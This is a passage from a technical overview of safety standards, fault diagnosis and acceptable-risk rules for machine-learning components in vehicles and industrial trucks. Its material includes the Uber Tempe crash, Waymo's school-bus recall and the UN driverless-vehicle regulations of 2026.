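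| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements | The training pictures show nobody in a wheelchair |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The automated driving system as a whole | The main driving function hands over to its fallback too late |

The documents overlap in subject, so engineers often need several of them for one function. For example, a lack of wheelchair users in the training pictures is a problem with an AI element and also leads to a functional insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 dates from December 2024. ISO/TS 5083 followed in 2025 and covers vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a journey without constant supervision.

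ISO 21448 requires engineers to analyse some hazards that ISO 26262 leaves to ordinary quality management. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 still requires further evaluation if someone could be harmed and the situation is not controllable in general. They warn against leaving an AI component out of the safety analysis just because it has no integrity level. In their example, a car offers hands-off driving on the wrong kind of road, and they propose requiring the car to confirm its location with more than one kind of sensing.

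The yard's trucks are industrial machines, so their engineers would instead use IEC 61508 and related machinery standards. *AI at work* (2021) names IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 as particularly important for machine control systems.

### A battery-charge estimator under ISO/PAS 8800

An electric car must estimate its battery's state of charge, the percentage of capacity remaining. If the estimate is too low, the car may continue charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. Conventional software calculates the charge from the current flowing in and out, the battery's resting voltage and a physical model. A neural network can instead learn from measurements how to estimate the charge.

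Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, used such a network in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) to show how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. They did not need ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and all conventional parts. Those parts include conventional software inside the AI system, such as a program that prepares sensor readings for the network. If the model cannot meet its safety requirements, the engineers must change the requirements or the surrounding system. For example, if a detector for yard trucks cannot recognise people in the dark, they might restrict the trucks to daylight.

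Skoglund and colleagues then added a conventional monitor, which checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. Engineers can develop this simple monitor to a high integrity level, but it must catch every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

They then treated the estimator as a sensor and used ISO 26262's list of sensor failures. A signal can go out of range, have a constant offset, become stuck at a plausible value or oscillate. For each failure, they decided whether the monitor or the AI component should handle it. They also identified two questions that do not arise with a conventional sensor: whether the training data represent the battery's real use, and whether the data will still do so in later years.

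#### Testing the network with faulty inputs

One part of the assessment tested how an existing network responds to corrupted sensor readings. The network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. Its data came from a single type of battery, and the six training cycles covered only discharging.

The computer stores each reading as a 64-bit number between 0 and 1. In each experiment, the researchers fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for the whole discharge. They tested both values for 62 bits in each of three inputs, for a total of 372 faults. A fault's effect depends on the bit and on the original reading.

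| Original reading | Fault | Corrupted reading | Still between 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Bit 12 stuck at 1 | 1.6 | No |
| 0.4 | Bit 11 stuck at 1 | 1.6 | No |
| 0.8 | Bit 11 stuck at 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | Bit 3 stuck at 0 | Almost 0 | Yes |

A simple range check would catch only the first two faults, so the monitor also needs to compare readings with other measurements.

Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors in the estimated charge, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature readings. The size of the corruption alone did not predict the size of the error. Among the faults that fixed a bit at 0, those in the temperature data changed the readings most but affected the estimate least, presumably because the network gives temperature less weight. Some faults had no effect at first. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, large errors began only when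 the battery had fallen below about 44% charge, because the bit was already 1 until then, so a short test with a full battery would have missed the fault.

These experiments show that the network needs protection from faulty inputs, but Skoglund and colleagues leave the question of whether the monitor provides it to future work. If the monitor and the network used the same voltage sensor, one faulty reading could cause errors in both. The tests also concern faulty inputs, a problem that ISO 26262 already covers. An assessor would need other evidence that the network works with an ageing battery or in freezing weather, when every sensor may be correct but the training data no longer match the conditions.

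### Aviation

In aviation, by contrast, the regulator develops guidance specifically for machine learning. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of a concept paper on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It introduces "learning assurance", which extends the usual tracing of requirements to cover the data, the training process and the trained model. Engineers verify the model after training and again after converting it into the software that will run on the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint development standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

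### Inside or outside the safety function

Some researchers want to extend existing standards to learned components. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviews each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, adapts it where necessary and adds new requirements to fill gaps. The main argument for this approach is that some useful functions, including automatic braking for pedestrians, require perception that nobody can specify completely. A ban on learned components could therefore prevent manufacturers from offering functions that save lives.

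The approach depends on finding adequate substitutes for the methods that no longer work. A better training set is easy to require, but it is difficult to show how much safer it makes the product. In 2018, the paper described the understanding of safe machine learning as "still in its infancy". TR 5469 listed many possible methods in 2024, but engineers still had to show that the set they chose was sufficient.

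The opposing position is that learned components should stay outside the safety function. *AI at work* reports that a 2020 ISO/IEC overview of trustworthy AI refers to conventional safety functions for safety-critical tasks. One example is a light barrier, which stops a machine when someone interrupts a beam. Some standards forbid AI in safety functions, according to TR 5469. AIST takes a milder version of this position, advising a redesign if a system's learned component would need AISL 3 or 4. Engineers can verify a conventional safeguard by established methods, and they do not have to verify it again after retraining the network unless the update changes what the safeguard has to do.

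A compromise is to add a conventional monitor, which *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes as a popular measure in functional safety. But TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, leaving little reason to use the learned component.

Whether engineers can keep a learned component out of the safety function depends largely on whether a conventional device can detect the danger in time. At 5 m/s, a yard truck has to start braking 7 m from a person, and its scanner can detect dark clothing at up to 10 m. The engineers can therefore leave the camera out of the safety function for people standing ahead of the truck. With the same brakes and delays, a truck on a motorway at 90 km/h would have to start braking 135 m away. A more powerful scanner might detect an object at that distance,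 but emergency stops for every plastic sheet would cause crashes. The motorway truck therefore has to recognise what is ahead, which makes it much harder to keep the learned component out of the safety function.

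## Locating the fault when a system with machine learning fails

Whether a learned component sits inside the safety function or outside it, engineers have to find out what went wrong after an accident. Suppose a yard truck hits a worker who is kneeling beside a pallet on a wet evening. The investigators have to establish:

- which component contributed to the accident;
- what was wrong in that component, such as its training data, labels, architecture, training process or weights;
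- what change would prevent a repeat.

In written code, finding one faulty line is often enough to identify the component, the mistake and the correction, as when a programmer has typed 0.7 m instead of 7 m as the braking distance. With a learned component, the mistake and the most practical correction can be in different parts of the system. The camera may have missed the worker because few training pictures showed anyone kneeling, yet the quickest way to prevent a repeat may be to keep the scanner's window clean.

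### No line to point at

A reviewer can look for a fault in an ordinary program by comparing it with its design, but Kuwajima and colleagues point out that a trained model has no design specification. A single weight of 0.31 can't be judged right or wrong on its own, because it affects the answers for many pictures and each answer depends on many weights. Retraining can produce a different model, so an error may disappear from the next version even though nobody has corrected its cause.

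Components can become tuned to one another's errors. Suppose the yard's detector reports people 1 m nearer than they are. The engineers who write the braking software notice that the trucks stop early, so they add 1 m to every distance, and the trucks stop in the right place. A later version of the detector measures distance correctly, and tests of the detector alone would show only an improvement, but the braking software still adds 1 m, so the trucks now stop 1 m too late.

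In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google used the word "entanglement" for the way a model mixes its inputs, so that changing one input alters how much the others count. They also warned that when models are chained so that one learns to correct the errors of the one before it, improving the earlier model can make the whole system worse.

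### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed a way to measure how much each component contributes to a system's failures. They tested it on software that writes captions for images, using three learned components in a row:

1. A visual detector lists words for the objects and activities in the image, with a score for each word.
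2. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions.
3. A reranker chooses the caption that fits the image best.

The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one component, fed the corrected output into the rest of the system, and had workers judge the final captions. This shows how the system would perform with a better component before anyone has built one. Running the full procedure on 1,000 images cost $1,850.

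| Component corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the visual detector would help more than improving the reranker, and the experiment showed the opposite.

Some corrections made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both. The drop and this last difference amount to about 10 images in 1,000 and could be due to chance, but individual cases show how this can happen. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the word, the language model gave a low probability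 to a bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

In another case, three components contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector gave "blender" a score of only 0.57, the language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

The method finds the component whose output would help most if improved, which may not be the most defective component. For example, the reranker comes last, so a person doing its job can throw out captions that earlier errors have spoiled. The method does not explain why the reranker chose badly, and it works only if people can read and correct what passes between the components.

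The yard's investigators could replay the accident in the same way, with corrected outputs from the camera or the scanner. If either device alone can stop the truck, correcting either one prevents the collision, so the replay cannot identify one of them as the cause. If the truck brakes hard only when both devices report a person, correcting just one does not prevent the collision, so neither seems to be at fault. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of corrections. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, from 8 for three components to 1,024 for ten.

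### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the automated driving system did.

| Time before impact | Automated driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
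| 5.2 s | The laser sensor detects her, and the system classifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
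| 0.2 s | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The changing classifications, which look most like a machine learning error, were dangerous because of a rule elsewhere in the software. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known movement. With her tracking history, it could have predicted that she was crossing the road even if it misclassified her. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

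Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Removing it would probably not have been enough to avoid the collision. At 44 mph, with braking at 7 m/s² and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to act, a car needs about 34 m to stop. It would have had to start braking 1.7 seconds before impact, but the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before. Without the delay, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at a much lower speed.

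Two other safeguards were missing. Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at her phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and did little to check whether operators paid attention.

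The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

No single fault caused Herzberg's death in the way that a mistyped number can cause a failure. Keeping the tracking history, leaving the factory braking on or having an attentive operator might each have saved her. Naming the operator first identifies a person who neglected her duty, but it doesn't establish that replacing her would be the best way to prevent a repeat. People supervise reliable automation poorly, while a correction to the tracking software works in every car at once.

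Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, and the car began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The revision included several changes, so the simulation shows that the new version would have handled the situation better, but not which change caused the improvement.

### Tools that look inside a neural network

Once investigators suspect a neural network, they need to find out what is wrong with it. Researchers have built fault-localisation tools for this, mostly to help developers whose networks train badly. These tools search for poor choices in the training setup, such as a wrong learning rate or activation function. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the weights, and the activation function is the formula that turns a neuron's combined input into its output.

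Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared four tools:

- Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without training the network.
- DeepDiagnosis monitors values such as weights and errors during training and compares them with known symptoms of trouble.
- UMLAUT combines similar monitoring with checks of the network's structure and settings.
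- DeepFD uses classifiers that its developers trained on examples of correct and deliberately damaged networks. It retrains the suspect network 20 times and looks for the same patterns.

The test used 22 faulty networks. Researchers had deliberately damaged 13 of them, and the other 9 came from questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues later gave the same faults to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model (*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, 2025). The table shows the average share of the known faults that each tool identified.

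| Tool | Only the known fix counts | Equally good fixes also count | Equally good fixes, 9 Stack Overflow faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 31% | 61% | 50% |
| Neuralint | 22% | 39% | 22% |
| UMLAUT | 21% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepDiagnosis | 15% | 20% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 91% | 79% |

The first two columns differ so much because a badly trained network can be fixed in many ways. The researchers searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 for each deliberately damaged network and 28 for each network from Stack Overflow. Which setting counts as the wrong one therefore depends partly on which one the developer happened to change.

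The tools also raise false alarms. UMLAUT recommended changing the last activation function to softmax in 20 of the 22 cases, although most of those networks already used it. Humbatova and colleagues left this misleading advice out of the scores, so a developer using the tool would have a worse experience than the table suggests.

GPT-4 found far more of the faults, partly by making more guesses. It gave 6.5 answers per network on average, and fewer than half of the fault types it named were correct, even counting alternative fixes as correct. Its answers also varied between runs. Kim and colleagues attribute its success to the large amount of similar code in its training data. That data may have included the Stack Overflow posts themselves, in which case the test would overstate how well GPT-4 can diagnose an unfamiliar network.

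Newer work concentrates on better tests and data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) finds that the choice of test procedure affects how well a tool seems to perform. It also finds that earlier evaluations measured reuse within the same program, where a tool already has data from other faulty versions, which is easier than diagnosing a new program. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides records of 14,227 training runs of programs adapted from Stack Overflow. In its trials, summaries of the whole training run revealed faults better than measurements from the final stage alone.

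### How real the test faults are

A high score is useful only if the faults in the test resemble those that developers face. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined five collections of supposedly real faults. For each fault, the study checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original source, and whether the data were realistic.

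Only 47 of the 305 faults analysed (15.4%) met all four conditions. Attempts to reproduce 90 faults, including some for which realistic data were not important, succeeded for 49. Most faults came from Stack Overflow, and many involved MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that is much simpler than pictures of a freight yard.

Two of the unrealistic faults are among the nine Stack Overflow faults in the comparison of tools. In one, the training data consist only of rows of ones and rows of zeros. In the other, a programmer's digit classifier was only 10% accurate because of an apparent typing mistake in preparing the data, and correcting it raised the accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's version of the fix also changes two activation functions and the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). A tool that identified only the real mistake would therefore have found one of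 three "faults".

The comparison also omits the kinds of fault that matter most in the yard. Kim and colleagues excluded deliberately damaged training data because the tools mainly check for faults in the network's structure and settings. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 has trained very successfully by these standards, so a tool that checks for failed training would probably find nothing wrong with it, even if its training pictures contained no kneeling workers.

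Engineers can also look for missing or mislabelled pictures by counting how many training pictures show people kneeling, or by using a heat map to see which parts of a picture influenced the network's answer. If the network relied on a sensible part of the picture but its answer still counts as wrong, Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that the label may be at fault. Engineers should check the label before they change the network.

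### Repair without diagnosis

Developers can sometimes repair a network without knowing what was wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this on 30 faulty networks. Random search, which tries different settings, significantly improved 17 of them. Two advanced search methods each improved 19. AutoTrainer, a rule-based repair tool that could not run on every network, improved 10. Three versions of GPT each improved 28.

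The successful random and advanced searches typically changed 80% to 90% of the settings, so a developer would have a better network but would not know which change had mattered. The GPT models do not seem to have diagnosed the faults either. Telling them where the fault was made little difference to their suggestions. For seven different faults in a program that sorts news articles, GPT-4's settings always led to about 81% accuracy, close to the 82% of the undamaged program. GPT-4 may simply have recommended settings that usually work for such a task.

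This is enough for a developer who wants a more accurate news sorter. An accident investigator also needs to know the cause, because the same gap in the data may affect other trucks or other detectors. After the yard's engineers retrain the detector with new settings, it may recognise the kneeling worker in the accident pictures but still miss a worker in a different pose.

Chance can also make a repair look successful. Kim and colleagues trained networks ten times when searching for alternative fixes, because a single run can do well by luck. Suppose the yard's old training procedure, repeated ten times, produces detectors that miss between 4% and 9% of kneeling workers. If one new detector misses 5%, the engineers can't conclude that their change helped.

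### Changing the weights directly

Weight-level repair changes some of a trained model's weights without changing its training data or architecture. A repair program looks for weights that strongly influence a wrong answer, then searches for values that correct that answer while keeping other answers the same. This can be much faster than retraining, but the changed weights also affect the model's answers for other pictures.

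A toy detector shows the problem. It measures how far an object has an upright shape (u), a low shape (l) and reflective strips (r), and reports a person if

2u + 0.2l + 0.5r > 1.

The detector misses a kneeling worker, who scores 0.7. The engineers try two repairs.

| Object | u, l, r | Original score | Weight of l raised to 0.6 | Weight of r raised to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling worker | 0.1, 1, 0.6 | 0.70 (missed) | 1.10 (detected) | 1.06 (detected) |
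| Pile of sacks | 0.25, 1, 0 | 0.70 (ignored) | 1.10 (false stop) | 0.70 (ignored) |
| Reflective sign | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 (ignored) | 0.50 (ignored) | 1.10 (false stop) |

With either repair, the detector finds the worker, but the first makes the truck stop for sacks and the second makes it stop for signs. Adjusting the weight for low shapes cannot separate the worker from the sacks, because both get the same score at any value of that weight. If the engineers later lower a weight to prevent false stops, the detector may miss people again. A real network has far more weights and must handle far more objects, so nobody can list all the side effects in a table.

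After repairing a detector, engineers need to test it on pictures that it handled correctly before. By the rule of three, they need about 30,000 independent pictures without a new error to show that the repair spoils fewer than 1 in 10,000 previously correct answers. They also need to keep a record of the repair, because retraining from the original data may undo it.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

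A correction also has to work on the road. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 robotaxis because the cars could drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the school year began in August. The district said five of them happened in November, after Waymo told it about software updates meant to solve the problem. The district reported further violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation.

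The later violations show that the changes did not eliminate the behaviour, but not whether the changes reduced it, because a growing fleet meets more stopped buses. A new violation may also have a different cause from the earlier ones. A car might fail to detect a bus's lights on one occasion, and on another detect them but wrongly determine that it may proceed.

A short period without violations would not have proved success either. The district counted a little more than one violation a week. By the rule of three, about three weeks without a violation would be good evidence of some improvement, but showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would take about 30 such weeks, most of a school year, with the same fleet and software throughout.

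Waymo could get stronger evidence by logging every encounter with a stopped school bus, including those in which the car behaved correctly, and calculating the share that ended in a violation. It could also replay the recorded encounters with the new software, although replays would not include situations the cars had never encountered.

### Designing a system for diagnosis

Engineers can make these investigations easier by deciding in advance what each component may do and what it must record. For the yard's truck, a useful log would contain:

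- the camera pictures and the version of the detector that processed them;
- the positions the detector reported, with its scores;
- the distances the scanner measured;
- each braking decision and the rule that produced it;
- the truck's actual speed and brake pressure.

All log entries need timestamps from the same clock. If the camera's clock is half a second off, a truck moving at 5 m/s appears 2.5 m from its true position, which could make a timely detection look late. With an accurate log, investigators can replace one recorded output with a corrected one and replay the accident. Nushi and colleagues corrected outputs in a similar way to find faults in an image-captioning system.

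The operator should also keep a record of how it produced each version of the detector. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend recording the model's structure, training data, settings, initial parameters and random seeds, so that engineers can reproduce the training. The yard's engineers could then retrain the detector with pictures of kneeling workers and leave everything else the same. If several retrainings removed the error, they would have evidence that the missing pictures had caused it.

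Limiting what the learned component can do also reduces the possible causes of a failure. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest enclosing a model in rule-based safeguards and using redundant, diverse components. The yard's camera, for example, cannot cancel a stop that the scanner has triggered. If the log shows that the scanner detected a person within 7 m and the brakes did not act, the failure lies between the scanner and the brakes, whatever the camera reported.

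The engineers can test such a design before they have trained a model. Kuwajima and colleagues propose assuming that the model makes errors at a set rate and checking whether the rest of the system tolerates them. For the truck in the yard, the engineers could simulate a camera that misses 1 person in 10,000 at random, then one whose misses cluster on wet evenings. If the truck is safe enough only in the first simulation, they know they need better protection in the rain.

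Engineers also need to test components separately and together. To test tracking alone, they could simulate a person walking steadily across the road while the classification changes every half second. Uber's tracking software would have failed this test because it lost the person's history at each change. Engineers still need to test the whole truck to find errors such as the extra metre in the braking software, where each component works as its own engineers intended.

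These measures can reduce performance, since an end-to-end network may perform better than separate components. However, an end-to-end network produces few intermediate results for people to check or correct. Nushi and colleagues suggest dividing such a system at points where people can understand the data that pass through. For the yard, one such point is the list of people and their positions. The designers could require the network to produce this list and the braking software to use nothing else from the camera. The software would lose any other information in the picture that might have improved braking, but after an accident investigators could check whether the kneeling worker was on the list.

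## Acceptable risk

The yard's operator has to decide before the first shift how much risk to accept. Fifty heavy trucks working among people will always carry some risk, so calling them safe can only mean that the risk satisfies some rule. HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle-engineering company, asks developers in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) to argue that a vehicle provides "an acceptable level of safety in the context of use". Besides collisions, the report lists hazards such as fire, an assault on board, and injuries from hard braking or a moving door. A rule that compares only crashes would leave out most of these.

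### Five rules

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British safety law. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. If the yard's camera and scanner share causes of failure, someone is injured about every five and a half years. Suppose a radar would halve that rate and cost €2,000 per truck over ten years. The operator would spend €100,000 to prevent 0.9 injuries, or about €110,000 per injury, which is hard to call grossly excessive when a truck can crush someone. Ethically, ALARP rests on the argument that nobody should have to bear a danger that someone else could cheaply remove. Its practical weakness is that it sets no fixed target, and the requirement changes as equipment becomes cheaper.

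**At least as good as the existing system** is a rule from French railways that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in use. Overall safety for passengers does not fall, and engineers can often measure the old system's safety record. But if that record is poor, a new system can be just as unsafe and still meet the rule.

**Positive risk balance** requires automated vehicles to cause less harm overall than human drivers. The European research project L3Pilot covers it in an annex to its *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2021). The ethical argument for the rule is that more people die if a vehicle that would reduce deaths is delayed. Crash statistics also make the rule fairly easy to apply, but comparing total harm does not show who is harmed.

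ISO 26262 defines safety as the **absence of unreasonable risk**. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral views make it unacceptable in the given context. This lets a regulator object to a needless or unfairly distributed danger even when the total risk seems acceptable. The definition has no numerical threshold, so someone has to judge which risks are unreasonable.

**The competent and careful driver** is a stricter standard than the average driver. Under this standard, a pedestrian can expect from a machine what the law expects from a person, and a company cannot excuse a crash by pointing out that drunk drivers crash more often. Investigators can also apply the standard to a single event. However, the careful driver is hypothetical, and a machine with laser sensors might be able to avoid crashes at night that no human could.

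The Scottish Law Commission considered three standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not have an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. The view that all three were too low also came up in its consultation. The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and to improve road safety overall.

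### One car, different verdicts

In this invented example, a million automated cars drive 10 billion miles a year.

| Deaths per 10 billion miles | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Competent and careful drivers | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Automated cars | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Automated cars with a night camera | 30 | 25 | 55 |

The automated cars have a positive risk balance because they prevent 30 deaths. They are also at least as good as the existing system if the regulator looks only at totals. But pedestrian deaths rise by a third, so people who may never ride in these cars face more risk while the occupants face less. A regulator could justifiably call that added risk unreasonable. The cars also do worse than careful drivers, with 70 deaths compared with 40.

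Suppose the night camera costs €10 per car per year. The fleet would spend €10 million to prevent 15 deaths, or about €670,000 per death prevented, so cars without the camera fail ALARP. With the camera, the cars are safer for both groups than average drivers were, but still less safe than careful drivers. Even cars that matched careful drivers, with 38 deaths, would fail ALARP if another cheap part could prevent five of those deaths.

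A stricter rule also requires more evidence. By the rule of three, a company needs 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than the average driver in the table, and 750 million to show that they are no worse than the careful driver.

Judging behaviour one event at a time can give a different answer from judging it by accident totals. The Cruise car in San Francisco met the standard of a careful driver at the first impact, which a human would probably not have avoided either. It failed that standard seconds later by driving on, and a good fleet record would not change that.

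### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted the first international ones for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The threshold combines two of the five rules by requiring a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

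*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The draft set no numerical limit on crashes and prescribed no technology.

Manufacturers must explain how they interpret "competent and careful". A July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or combine approaches. The proposal does not presume that any one approach is better, but it calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers.

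An earlier rule, UN Regulation 157, is more specific. It covers systems that drive on motorways under limited conditions. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation uses two driver models to determine which collisions are preventable in three types of motorway event. The regulation also sets a minimum following distance, which is 26.7 m at 60 km/h in the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database. An inspector can measure that distance directly, without having to assess an argument that the system drives carefully.

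The 2026 rules require manufacturers to present that argument in a safety case, which sets out claims, reasoning and evidence. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. Manufacturers also need a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically.

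#### Fallback

When a vehicle cannot continue safely, its fallback must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for what other standards call a minimal risk condition. Some systems may instead ask a person in the vehicle to take over. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed an amendment on these systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It would make clear that the system must carry out the fallback itself if the person has too little time to take over. People's take-over times vary by many seconds, so this condition could determine whether an unprepared person has to steer out of an emergency.

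The UK has asked what a vehicle should do if the remote support it expects does not arrive. Waymo's cars faced this problem in the San Francisco power cut. Canada wants the rules to give examples of where a vehicle may stop, such as in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space.

#### In-service reporting

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities, and the vehicles must store data for this purpose. The standards body SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared operating domain shows that it is one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A vehicle that stops once for no reason on an empty road might not pose an unreasonable risk, but one repeatedly doing so in front of lorries would.

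Regulators are also looking for leading indicators. The European Commission presented research on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that it ranks a random normal drive as more dangerous than a random crash about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures can help to direct attention, but they cannot replace an investigation.

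### Two instruments and their dates

WP.29 adopted the rules in two legal forms because its members belong to different treaties.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Legal effect | Authorities approve vehicle types, with mutual recognition between countries applying it | Each country decides how to put all or part of it into national law |
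| Date | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | Adopted in June 2026, with no common date for national rules |

The United Nations (2026) issued the official notice for Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them object. Countries can also accept it but choose not to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate, with entry into force expected in roughly one month.

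NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for the global technical regulation and to notify WP.29 if it cannot adopt the text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. The firm notes that the draft is less prescriptive than American vehicle standards, which by law must be specific and objective. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027. China's delegate said that the country has based a national rule on the draft but added more detailed provisions, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

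### Who judges the argument

Approval by safety case gives the manufacturer a great deal of influence, because the manufacturer defines a careful driver, selects much of the evidence and argues that the evidence is sufficient. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

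ETSC objects to relying on an audit alone to check that a vehicle will obey another country's traffic rules, and wants tests on that country's roads. In September 2026, the UK found that Regulation 185 contained some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan has raised the concern that an authority may struggle to check a manufacturer's explanation of an end-to-end system because it can see little of how the system reaches its decisions.

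Regulators say that no fixed set of tests could cover everything a driverless car will meet. An EU rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires documents showing freedom from unreasonable risk, in addition to tests, because the systems are complex. The UN rules also let authorities demand demonstrations, audits and further tests. The draft guidance allows these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. In-service reports then show whether the manufacturer's predictions were right.

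This answers the complaint that manufacturers assess their own products, but it does not set a common standard for acceptable risk. One authority might accept the invented car with 70 deaths because total deaths fall, while another rejects it because more pedestrians die. Under Regulation 185, the more lenient decision could carry over to other countries. Authorities could reduce this risk by having manufacturers state their rule and comparison group before collecting data, and report results for pedestrians separately. The interpretation guidance may also help, but its adoption is planned for March 2027, after the regulation is expected to take effect. Proposals from the next phase of work are due by January 2029.

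### Learned safety components in EU machinery

The yard's trucks are industrial machines that stay off public roads, so in the EU they would come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It has a category for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and for machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer cannot certify these systems alone. A notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, must examine the design, check the individual machine or approve the manufacturer's full quality system.

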